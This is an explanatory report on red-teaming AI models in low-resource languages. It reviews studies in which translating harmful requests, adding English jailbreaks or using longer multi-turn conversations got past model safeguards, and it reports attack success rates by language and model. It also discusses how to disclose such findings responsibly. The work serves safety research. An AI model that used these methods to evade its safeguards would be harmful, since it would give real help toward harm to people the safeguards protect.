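# Publishing red-teaming results for low-resource languages: limitations and dual-use risks

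## What does it mean to red-team an AI model in a low-resource language?

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Most of this work happens in English. Since 2023, researchers have repeated it in other languages, including many with little digital text. They have found that some models answer harmful requests in those languages that they refuse in English.

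*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. The researchers asked ChatGPT the same question about self-harm in four languages. The model declined to answer in English and Chinese, which both have plenty of text on the web, but its replies tended to be unsafe in two languages with less web text.

Suppose a team finds the same pattern today, with a request for help in making a weapon. If the team publishes, the developer has a reason to fix the fault, and people who use the model in that language learn that its protections are weak, but so does anyone looking for a way around them. If the team doesn't publish, the fault may remain. The team could also choose how much to disclose, from one sentence about a weakness in some group of languages to a report that names the model and the language and prints the request with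 the model's answer.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing AI models, however many people speak it. Nearly half of all web content is in English, the first language of about one person in twenty. Deng and colleagues sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They counted languages above 1% as high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% as medium-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource. By that rule, Bengali is low-resource, although they put its native speakers at 285 million. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, is also low-resource. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls such languages, which are in vigorous daily use but have almost no digital presence, "Invisible Giants".

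Ivanova (2026) compares Yoruba and Polish in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Polish has 40 million, but Yoruba scores two and Polish four on a zero-to-five scale that grades languages by their available data.

In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers that study low-resource languages and found no agreed definition of the term. The most common criterion was a lack of data, but some papers used the number of native speakers, a lack of basic software tools or a shortage of money. By a lack of data, papers usually meant too few labelled examples and only rarely too little digitised text. So a language can have a fair amount of raw text and still lack the labelled data that safety work needs.

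Safety studies can also classify the same language differently. Deng and colleagues count Swahili as low-resource, but *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) places it in the third of four tiers, above the paper's low-resource group. An average for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover different languages in different papers.

### What the testers measure

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer might train a model to decline requests for poison recipes, add a filter that blocks such requests before they reach the model, and suspend users who keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "defence-in-depth" for independent layers like these, where the others can still work if one fails. Many language studies test only the first layer, the model's training, because the researchers download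 an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy) and run it themselves, without the filters a company might add to its own service.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped, for example by wrapping the request in fiction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, separately measures whether a model gives a harmful answer to a plain harmful request and whether it behaves worse once a tester has altered that request with an adversarial technique. Translation is hard to classify under this distinction. A harmful request in Yoruba is plain if a native speaker typed it but altered if someone translated it from English to dodge a refusal, even though the model may receive identical text in both cases.

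The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful requests that draw a harmful answer ÷ all harmful requests tested

If a team sends 400 harmful requests and gets 80 harmful answers, the attack success rate is 20%. Deciding which replies count as harmful is difficult. Ifebi and colleagues discard incoherent replies and then count every remaining reply that an automatic judge does not label a refusal. But a reply that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing harmful. Ivanova reports that one model, tested in one language, complied with 24% of the harmful requests but had an attack success rate of 16%.

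A harmful answer does not always make anyone more dangerous. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with what they could do without it. An alarming answer gives almost no uplift if it repeats the first page of a web search, but an answer that gets a novice past a step where they would otherwise have given up gives a good deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely including a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools.

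Something is dual-use if it can be used both to protect people and to harm them. The standard examples come from biology, where knowledge that helps to make a vaccine can also help to make a weapon. A set of harmful test requests in twenty languages is also dual-use, because the developer can run it to check whether a fix worked, and an outsider can run it to find the weaknesses that remain.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

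The language gap is the difference between how well a model's safeguards work in English and in another language. The main explanation starts with the two stages in which developers build models.

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict text using an enormous and varied collection, much of it from the web. It picks up many languages this way, including some that nobody set out to teach it. In the second stage, the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, using far fewer examples, most of them in English. As a result, the model may understand a harmful request in another language but fail to refuse it.

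*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this failure "mismatched generalization", meaning that safety training does not extend to an area where the model is capable. The paper covers jailbreaks in general, with tests on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, and translation is only one of its examples, but the idea fits languages well. It also implies that the problem should be worst in languages that the model can process well enough to follow a request but for which its training included few refusals. If the model can barely process the language, it is more likely to produce garbled text, which accidentally limits how much it helps an attacker.

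*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Model size also seems to matter. In tests across 12 European languages, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong safety behaviour in a large model, Llama-70B, while smaller models struggled, especially where data was scarce. Finding a gap in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model has the same gap.

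Researchers have also looked inside models for the signal associated with refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that models often register a low-resource request as harmful, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that for harmful requests in four African languages, the signal was mostly less than a tenth as strong as in English. The two teams differ on how far models represent harm in the same way across languages, but on either account the English safeguard is weaker in low-resource languages, roughly as mismatched generalisation predicts.

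One reason developers don't just add refusal examples in every language is that someone has to write and check them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most safety methods were designed for English and depend on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages. Developers also need tests in a language to notice the problem at all, and those are scarce too. The review found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

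### The speaker and the outsider

Two quite different people can end up with the harmful answer. Deng and colleagues called their situations "unintentional" and "intentional".

In the unintentional case, someone uses the model in their own language and meets harmful content without trying to bypass its safeguards. The person may be in distress, or may just want advice about something they bought. Lemofouet and colleagues describe examples, collected by another researcher, of a model recommending toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. Such questions can be harmless, so refusing would not have been the right answer, and a test made up only of harmful requests would miss the problem. Testers also treat some ordinary speech as an attack. For example, mixing languages within a sentence can weaken a model's safeguards, but it is how people normally talk in much of Africa.

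In the intentional case, an outsider whose harmful request is refused in English uses machine translation to ask again in a language they may not speak. If that fails, they can try another language, which an ordinary speaker cannot easily do. But they have to translate the answer back, and they may be unable to tell whether translation has changed a crucial detail.

Researchers often use a single attack success rate to describe the risk for both of these people, but it fits neither very well. Deng and colleagues concluded from their tests that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident. But every request in their test set was harmful, so the result measures how often a model answers harmful questions unsafely, not how often speakers ask them or get bad advice on innocent subjects. For the outsider, the rate doesn't measure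 uplift, because a fluent but useless answer can count as a success.

The distinction matters for publication because the same detail can help both a speaker of the language and an outsider who wants to misuse the model. A Hausa speaker deciding whether to trust a chatbot's medical advice needs to know how it performs in Hausa, so a warning about "low-resource languages" is of little use. But the name of the language is also the detail the outsider would most want. A developer needs the name and the test requests, and can get both privately.

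### What a red-teaming paper contains

The team in the opening case must decide what to publish as well as whether to publish, because the parts of a red-teaming paper can be released separately. *Minionese* is a fairly typical example. Its central claim is that safety training remains brittle across languages, so English-only testing is not enough. It supports this claim with attack success rates for three open-weight models in 18 languages, reported for each language and averaged over groups. For the test set, Ifebi and colleagues used 385 harmful requests from an existing English collection, each paired with a harmless request of similar length and structure, and machine-translated both. They also released their benchmark and analysis code.

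From the claim alone, a developer learns that there is something to look for, but outside researchers have almost nothing to check. Rates let readers compare models and see whether a repair has worked. An average over a group of languages is often enough for this, while a table with one row per language shows where each model is weakest. The test requests let others repeat the experiment. How much they add to what is already public depends on where they came from. A machine translation of a well-known English list is easy to reproduce, but requests that native speakers have corrected, or rewritten to fit local circumstances, save outsiders skilled work. Code saves labour for everyone who downloads it.

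Many papers also print sample answers, usually under a content warning. Deng and colleagues did so in their opening figure. Wei and colleagues were more guarded, leaving out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks and describing in general terms how they had built them. Sample answers let a reader judge whether the model gave real help or merely failed to refuse, which the rates don't show. But when the help is real, printing the answer in full passes it on to every reader.

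## What did the first studies publish in 2023, and how did the authors defend it?

In October 2023, three research teams reported that leading AI models were less safe outside English. Two of the teams tested low-resource languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) of Brown University used machine translation to get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Deng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, had native speakers translate their requests and tested both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both teams named every language in their main tests and published a success rate for each.

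### Twelve languages and one version of GPT-4

The Brown team used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests in English, into four low-resource, four medium-resource and four high-resource languages. They sent all the translated requests to one version of GPT-4, dated June 2023, then translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand.

The team counted a reply as a successful attack if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or suggested at least one step towards it. They recorded a refusal if GPT-4 declined or replied that it did not understand the language. They labelled garbled text, misreadings and answers with nothing usable "unclear".

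In English, five of the 520 requests succeeded, just under 1%. The rate was 79% for the low-resource group, 22% for the medium-resource group and 11% for the high-resource group. A request counted as a success for a group if it worked in any of that group's four languages. The team chose this measure to imitate an attacker who keeps trying.

A single attempt did much worse. The best low-resource language reached 53%, and the four averaged 35%. Most of the distance between 35% and 79% is simply what four tries will do. If the attempts were independent of one another, the chance that at least one works would be one minus the chance that all four fail. With the published rates of 53%, 43%, 29% and 16%, that gives

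1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 0.84

The real figure is a little lower because the same requests tended to fail in several languages. The other two groups follow the same pattern:

| Language group | Average for one language | Combined rate if attempts were independent | Combined rate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| Medium-resource | 8% | 29% | 22% |
| High-resource | 3% | 13% | 11% |

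The language gap appears on either measure, but 79% is the success rate for someone who sends each request four times and sorts through the replies. The number of attempts affects one of the paper's bolder claims, that translation matched or beat the best existing jailbreaks. The strongest English jailbreak in the comparison succeeded 56% of the time with one attempt per request. Translation beat it only with four attempts, and the best single language roughly matched it.

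Many of the replies were also unclear, especially in the two low-resource languages with the lowest success rates. Yong and colleagues noted that the harmful answers were less detailed than those from an English jailbreak. In one example they printed as a success, the model recommended a VPN, an ordinary privacy tool, in reply to a request for help evading government censorship.

Another was the beginning of a reply about explosives, which the team cut off partway through the first step. This kept any dangerous content out of the paper, but it also meant readers couldn't judge whether there had been any. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, sent GPT-4 the same request, read the replies in full and found nothing in them that would help anyone build a bomb. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), members of the same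 group, write that the reply opened much like the published one, and they thought they had reproduced the result until they read on and found only vague advice. This was one request out of 520, so it does not overturn the overall rate, but it was the original paper's most alarming example.

### The same question with native speakers

In a pilot study, Deng and colleagues machine-translated 15 harmful requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT. On average, about 11% of replies were unsafe in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

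For the main study, they added 300 requests from a red-teaming dataset released by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages, three from each resource group, and other native speakers checked a sample. The replies were machine-translated back into English, and GPT-4 judged them. In the pilot, its judgements had agreed closely with those of human labellers.

When the team sent the requests as they stood, both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time in English. ChatGPT's rate rose to 4% in the high-resource group and 15% in the low-resource group, while GPT-4's rose to 4% and 10%. ChatGPT answered at least one version of a request unsafely across the three low-resource languages for 35% of requests, and GPT-4 did so for 23%.

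The team then repeated the test with an English jailbreak from a public website attached to every request. In English, the jailbreak alone raised the unsafe rate to 72% for ChatGPT and 28% for GPT-4. Across the nine other languages, the averages were 81% and 41%, and a language's resource group no longer made much difference. Translation therefore added roughly ten percentage points for someone who already had a working English jailbreak.

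Both teams tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the Brown team found a combined rate of 79% for low-resource languages, while Deng and colleagues found 23%. They used different requests, translators and judges, and the Brown team allowed four attempts instead of three. Most of the difference, however, seems to come from the choice of languages. On the five languages that both teams tested, their rates for GPT-4 differ by at most six points. The Brown team classed none of those five as low-resource. Deng and colleagues classed one as low-resource that the Brown team classed as medium-resource, and both teams found a rate of about 13% for it. The 79% comes from four particular languages and is a poor guide to low-resource languages in general.

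### Two defences of publishing

Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness before they published, and they defended full public disclosure. They argued that people who wanted to misuse GPT-4 would have found the method anyway, because it was simple and anyone could use the translation tools it needed. They also argued that publication would draw attention to languages that safety research had neglected.

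Deng and colleagues offered a shorter defence. In their ethics statement, they discouraged misuse and committed to releasing the test requests so that others could look for weaknesses and work on fixing them. The statement did not mention telling OpenAI. They also reprinted the full English jailbreak, which was already public.

Deng and colleagues released human translations, while the Brown team's test set was only a machine translation of a public list. The human translations seemed to offer an attacker more, but they apparently gave an outsider no advantage in getting past the safeguards. When Deng and colleagues replaced them with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose slightly, from 10% to 11%. The human translations were mainly useful to testers, who need to know that a model is answering the question they meant to ask.

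Deng and colleagues also published a possible fix. They had ChatGPT write example requests and suitable replies and translate them into the nine languages, then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of the model on the 500 resulting pairs. This reduced the rate of unsafe responses outside English from 10% to 4%, and from 81% to 60% with the jailbreak attached. But as the team raised the share of safety examples in the training data from none to all, the model's average accuracy on two general tests fell from 47% to 35%. Still, OpenAI could have tried the same approach as soon as the paper appeared.

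### Would others have found it anyway?

Careful readers could almost certainly have worked out the general claim, that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in languages with little data, without these studies. In March 2023, OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had designed and tested its safety measures "primarily in English", as *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) recounts. The report also showed that GPT-4 could follow requests in such languages. On a machine-translated knowledge test, the model scored between 77% and 81% in three languages that OpenAI called low-resource, against 85.5% in English. In July, Wei and colleagues had also published their theory of mismatched generalisation.

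Three teams published in the same month. The third paper, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), tested four models in ten widely spoken languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses 1% of the time in English and 16% on average in the other nine. Deng and colleagues cited neither of the other two papers, which suggests that they reached the finding independently. The fact that researchers found it quickly does not prove that criminals would have, but the idea took no special skill, and withholding it for long would probably have been futile.

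The evidence of rediscovery covers only the general claim, not the names of the languages or their rates. Neither of the other teams tested any of the four languages in the Brown team's low-resource group, and even the 30-language pilot left them out. An outsider with a translation tool could have worked through the remaining languages by trial and error, so the published table probably saved them little more than some time. This suggests that the table did little harm, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing it.

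The simplicity of the method does not justify publishing the table. If one sentence can describe an attack, publishing that sentence creates most of the danger and gives most of the warning. OpenAI could have received the table privately. And if attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves, OpenAI might soon have found it too, which reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the harm.

A better argument for the table is that it let other people check the work. Comparing the two GPT-4 results requires a rate for each language from both teams. Without those rates, a reader would see 79% and 23% for the same model and might reasonably conclude that one team had made a mistake. This scientific benefit is real, but it went mainly to other researchers, and the team could have shared the table with them on request.

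### What the press repeated

The Brown team hoped to draw attention to neglected languages, but much of the attention they got went to the details of their results. ITPro's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* named one of the languages in its headline and listed all twelve in the article, with the success rates for each group. Search Engine Journal reprinted the success rate of every language as a list.

The combined rate was also easy to mistake for the rate in a single language. The Decoder named two "rare languages" and reported that GPT-4 gave harmful advice 79% of the time for languages such as these, although neither came near that figure alone. Yong's (2024) summary of the paper for a general audience, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put a single language next to "nearly 80%" in the introduction and explained only further down that attacks in any individual language succeeded about half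 the time at best.

Someone who read only the news coverage could therefore have learned which languages to try first, and sometimes overestimated how well they would work. News reports repeated the caveats less consistently, although ITPro did mention the incomprehensible replies. Publishing only group averages would have supported the same point about English-centred safety training, but speakers of the four languages would not have learned from them that the warning applied to them.

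It is harder to tell whether the research the team wanted to encourage benefited from the attention. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between safety research on English and on other languages was still growing. The 2023 papers clearly did not close that gap, though it might have grown faster without them.

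### Did OpenAI respond?

Telling a developer first is useful if the developer can act before the findings become public. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher and the developer agree on a delay before publication or follow a standard one. Search Engine Journal called the team's early warning the normal and responsible way to proceed, but neither it nor the other coverage mentions how much notice OpenAI got or whether the two sides agreed on a date. A short delay might not have helped much, because extending safety training to many languages takes longer than patching a line of code.

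Little is known about how OpenAI responded. According to BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info*, which relied on reporting by the technology site The Register, OpenAI agreed to consider the paper when the researchers contacted it. The Register also tried the request about explosives itself and got a partly nonsensical answer. ITPro asked OpenAI for comment but had received no reply by the time it published, in January 2024 at the earliest, about three months after the paper first appeared.

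The only sign of a fix comes from a BGR reporter, who made a similar request to ChatGPT, was refused, and concluded that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem. One refusal is very weak evidence, because the Brown team's success rate in the language the reporter used was below half, so a single attempt would probably have failed even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The reporter also used the ChatGPT service, which OpenAI could update at any time, whereas the study had tested a fixed version of the model. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it changed anything because of the paper. In 2026, researchers were still finding weaker safeguards outside English in other companies' models.

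## Does asking in a low-resource language still get past safeguards in 2026?

Translation alone usually fails to get past the safeguards of the most recently tested models, and some of those models are less safe in English than in any other language. Most of the evidence comes from two studies published in May 2026. Neither includes the strongest models now available, and developers publish little about how safe those models are in low-resource languages.

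### Some models are weakest in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reused the 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had translated in 2023. They sent the requests, in English and nine other languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe, and two human checkers agreed with its verdicts on at least 93% of a sample.

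The rate of unsafe answers stayed below 7% across the ten languages for all GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations, but reached 28% for the worst Grok configuration.

English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations, but 20 of those 22 came from four Grok models and one DeepSeek model. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so the count makes the pattern look broader than it is. The GPT models mostly followed the older pattern, with their highest rates in low-resource languages.

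Grok's configurations gave unsafe answers 22% of the time in English and 12% in their safest language. The team checked whether Grok only looked safer in other languages because it had misunderstood the requests, but this happened only about 2% of the time. Reading pairs of answers by hand, they found detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language. They cannot explain the pattern, but suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. Someone who wants a harmful answer from one of these models gains nothing by switching from English to another language.

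The team repeated the test with requests from Wang and colleagues' 2023 study and again found 22 configurations that were weakest in English, this time out of 53. They treat this as confirmation, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations on the list. The second test also covered mostly widely spoken languages, so it is weaker evidence about low-resource ones. Whether a model is weakest in English seems to depend partly on which requests and languages the testers choose.

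### Separating the language from the request

An attack success rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may have weak safeguards in general, the request may be hard to recognise as harmful, or something may go wrong only in one language. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of marks. Here the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

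The method estimates four main quantities:

- the model's general robustness, meaning how reliably it answers safely whatever the request
- the request's difficulty, meaning how hard models find it to answer safely in English
- the language's difficulty, meaning how much less safe models are in that language across all requests
- the request-specific gap, meaning how much less safely models handle one request in one language than the other estimates predict

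There is also an adjustment for a model that is unusually strong or weak in a particular language. The formula is:

chance of a safe answer = σ(a × [(robustness + adjustment) − (request difficulty + language difficulty + gap)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *a* measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose *a* is 1, the adjustment is 0 and the model's robustness is 2. The model then has an 88% chance of safely answering a request of difficulty 0 in English. In a language of difficulty 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If the request also has a gap of 1 in that language, it falls to 62%.

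The method can separate these quantities because every model received every request in every language. The estimate for a language rises when models do worse on nearly every request in it, while the gap for a request rises when they do worse on only that request in that language. The gap is what the other estimates leave unexplained, so it does not identify a cause, and a mistranslated request can produce a gap.

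In the two languages with the least data, models handled 34% and 44% of requests less safely than in English, even after accounting for the language's overall effect. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so a test that sends each request once can miss failures that a persistent user would find.

For anyone deciding what to publish, the more interesting finding is how well the results could be predicted. The team hid a fifth of them and tried to predict those from the rest, scoring each method by how often it ranked a safe result above an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Predicting from the language alone scored 0.53, while predicting from how models had handled the same request in the same language scored 0.90.

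The first score is so low partly because Grok's and GPT's results differ from their English results in opposite directions, so the differences cancel out in an average. The language may matter more within one model. But a language's average rate is evidently a poor guide to how another model will behave.

Results for individual requests carried over much better. When the team left out all of one company's models, the other companies' results for each request and language still predicted the missing results with a score of 0.86. The models were roughly the same age, so this may not hold for later ones. Still, it suggests that a list of successful translated requests would help an attacker against more models than a table of rates by language would.

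### Plain translation and longer conversations

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from the same five companies, using English and four African languages. All four African languages are low-resource by Deng and colleagues' threshold. They machine-translated requests from the same 2023 collection and kept the 47 with the best translations.

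Only one model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17%, or about eight of the 47 requests. Every model had its lowest rate in English, so the gap was in the same direction as in 2023. The differences in harmful answers between languages were not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a modest gap.

In 2023, plain requests in low-resource languages got past safeguards 15% of the time for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4, and the rate is now mostly below 10%. This is a much smaller improvement than Marx and Dunaiski conclude. They mistakenly compare their results with the 83% that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT in one of the same languages, in a test that attached an English jailbreak to every request.

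A comparison with the Brown team's study gives better evidence of improvement. That team had its highest success rate, 53% on GPT-4, in one of the four African languages. In the new test, six of the seven models stayed at or below 10% in that language. The requests were different, but the two 2023 studies got similar rates in the languages they shared, so the different requests probably don't explain the whole fall.

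Longer conversations, in which the harmful aim emerges over several messages, worked far more often. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 such conversations from an existing collection and sent the messages to all seven models, first in English and then in machine translation. The collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded against some model, so high success rates are unsurprising. Native speakers then adapted the conversations by hand and responded to what three of the models wrote.

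| Conversations | Scripted messages, seven models | Human testers, three models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Four African languages, average | 57% | 68% |
| All five languages, equal weight | 60% | 72% |

The paper reports an overall rise from 59.8% to 75.8%. The 59.8% figure is a simple average of the five languages, but 75.8% is higher than the simple average of the human testers' rates, so it must be weighted differently.

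Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise mainly to better translation, and the two languages with the worst machine translations did draw more garbled or irrelevant replies. But the rate in English rose by 15 points with no translation, more than the average rise in the African languages. The human testers could also change course when a model resisted, and they did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven models. The tester's skill made a large difference too. In one language, one speaker succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%.

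With scripted messages, switching from English to a low-resource language lowered the attack success rate by 16 points on average. In 2023, by contrast, Deng and colleagues found that translating an English jailbreak raised its success rate by about ten points. For the models in the newer test, machine-translating a conversation that worked in English would usually have made it less effective.

### New papers, old models

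Marx and Dunaiski's paper is dated May 2026, but they tested GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, released later that year. The paper cites web statistics from April 2025, which suggests that they did much of the work about a year before it appeared. Zhang and colleagues included some newer models, such as a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, but also GPT-4o mini and the even older Claude 3 Haiku. The OpenAI models they tested were all small, cheap and older than GPT-5.2, which they used to grade the answers.

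The team probably tested small models partly because collecting 1.9 million answers from a flagship model would be expensive. It cites its budget as the reason for leaving out open-source models. Small models are still worth testing, because many companies build cheap or free services on them. But the results may not apply to flagship models, since larger models seem to refuse more consistently across languages. Larger models also tend to understand low-resource languages better, so when a safeguard fails, the answer may be more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

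### What developers report by language

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these languages is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' threshold. The model gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company can add to every conversation) and 99.5% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on Claude.ai.

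Each figure pools all seven languages, so a reader cannot see whether the model did worse in one of them. Suppose the test had the same number of requests in each language. A model that failed on 3% of requests in six languages and 19% in the seventh would get the same overall score as Fable 5.1 did without the instructions. The Claude.ai figure could hide only a smaller gap, because even if every failure had occurred in one language, the failure rate there would have been about 3%.

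Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters and monitoring that it uses in its products. It also tested longer conversations but does not say in which languages. The card separately reports results from two benchmarks of the model's multilingual abilities, but a high score on them would not show that the model refuses harmful requests equally well in each language.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports in a summary of safety results that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and was better at avoiding needless refusals. A model can improve overall in such a comparison while remaining weak in a language that makes up a small part of the test.

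Filters need testing in many languages too. OpenAI offers open-weight models that other companies can use to classify content under their own policies. Its October 2025 *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* assesses the models' language skills with a general knowledge exam in 14 languages. OpenAI acknowledges that the exam does not directly measure how well the models classify content. A filter could pass the exam in a language and still miss a threat phrased in local slang.

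Governments have also begun to run tests. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere assessed how well safeguards held and the quality of refusals. Refusal quality matters to someone in distress, who needs more than a bare refusal.

### How much of the 2023 picture remains

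As in 2023, safeguards work unevenly across languages, and low-resource languages remain a weak point for some models. Lemofouet and colleagues found a persistent gap in their August 2026 review, although many of the studies they covered tested older models.

The size and direction of the gap have changed. No model in either May study matches the one the Brown team described, whose safeguards almost never failed in English but often failed in low-resource languages. Some models are weakest in English, and those that are weaker in other languages are usually weaker by a few percentage points when the request is plain.

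The May studies do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the developers' results above do not show how their newest models behave in low-resource languages. Outsiders also know little about how well companies' filters work in those languages, or whether longer conversations still get past the safeguards of current flagship models. The two studies together cover only six low-resource languages and leave out three of the four in which the Brown team found its high rates, so they provide no evidence on whether those three are safer now.

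### When a published rate goes out of date

A published rate describes the version of a model that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, and academic papers often take longer to come out. A company can also change the model behind a web service without announcing how the change affected any particular language. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a rate still applies.

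The true rate can rise or fall from one model to the next. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released before it. Even the figures for an unchanged model can shift, because Anthropic updates its tests between system cards.

Old figures also keep appearing in new papers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the Brown team's 79% as early evidence without mentioning that it combines attempts in four languages. Marx and Dunaiski cite the 83% without mentioning that it was measured with a jailbreak attached. A reader who sees either number in a 2026 paper could easily take it as a fair measure of what translation alone can do.

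Outdated rates probably cause more trouble for speakers of the language than for attackers, who can try an old method a few times to see whether it still works. Speakers can't easily check an old warning, so they may avoid a model that is now safe or trust a newer one that isn't. Researchers can help by listing the exact model version, settings and test dates beside each rate, and by rerunning the same requests on later versions and reporting when the result changes.

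The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. An attack success rate measured on such a model stays accurate for every unmodified copy, so it remains both a warning and a hint to attackers for as long as people use the model. The rate may not hold for modified copies. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards, even when the training data was harmless. A group that adapts an open-weight model to its own language could therefore make it less safe without intending to, and would need to test it again.

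## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

An attack success rate is good evidence that a model sometimes gives harmful answers in a language. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or of whether the model is safer in one language than in another. The biggest problem is that a model that doesn't understand a request will rarely give a harmful answer, so it looks safe. Poor translations, unreliable judges and badly chosen requests can also make the rate too high or too low.

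### When a model doesn't understand the request

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and understanding separately. The team compiled 400 harmful requests in English, adapting 172 from existing collections and writing 228 about Nigerian situations. A native Yoruba-speaking linguist corrected a machine translation of the requests, and a native speaker of Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares many words with English, translated them from scratch. The team sent all three versions to six models, none of them recent, and two native speakers of each language scored a sample of the answers.

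The team calculated the attack success rate in the usual way, as a share of all requests. Two of its other measures matter most here:

- comprehension rate = requests the model understood ÷ all requests
- cross-lingual safety gap = attack success rate in the other language − attack success rate in English

A positive gap means that the model gave more harmful answers in the other language. A negative gap can mean that it was safer there, or just that it understood less. The averages for the six models show how easily a reader could confuse the two:

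| Average of six models | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 26% | 31% | 19% |
| Refusal rate | 36% | 30% | 9% |
| Comprehension rate | 78% | 68% | 40% |

Yoruba has the lowest attack success rate, but the models hardly ever refused in Yoruba. Often their output didn't address the request at all. One model repeated the request word for word, and another produced the same greeting over and over.

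The clearest case is Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its attack success rate was 0.13 in English and 0.01 in Yoruba, a gap of −0.12, which looks like a big improvement in safety. But it understood 0.99 of the English requests and only 0.08 of the Yoruba ones. The team scored 2,160 answers across six models and three languages, or about 120 for each combination, so the rates correspond roughly to these counts:

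- English: 16 harmful answers, 119 requests understood, 16 ÷ 119 ≈ 13%
- Yoruba: 1 harmful answer, 10 requests understood, 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

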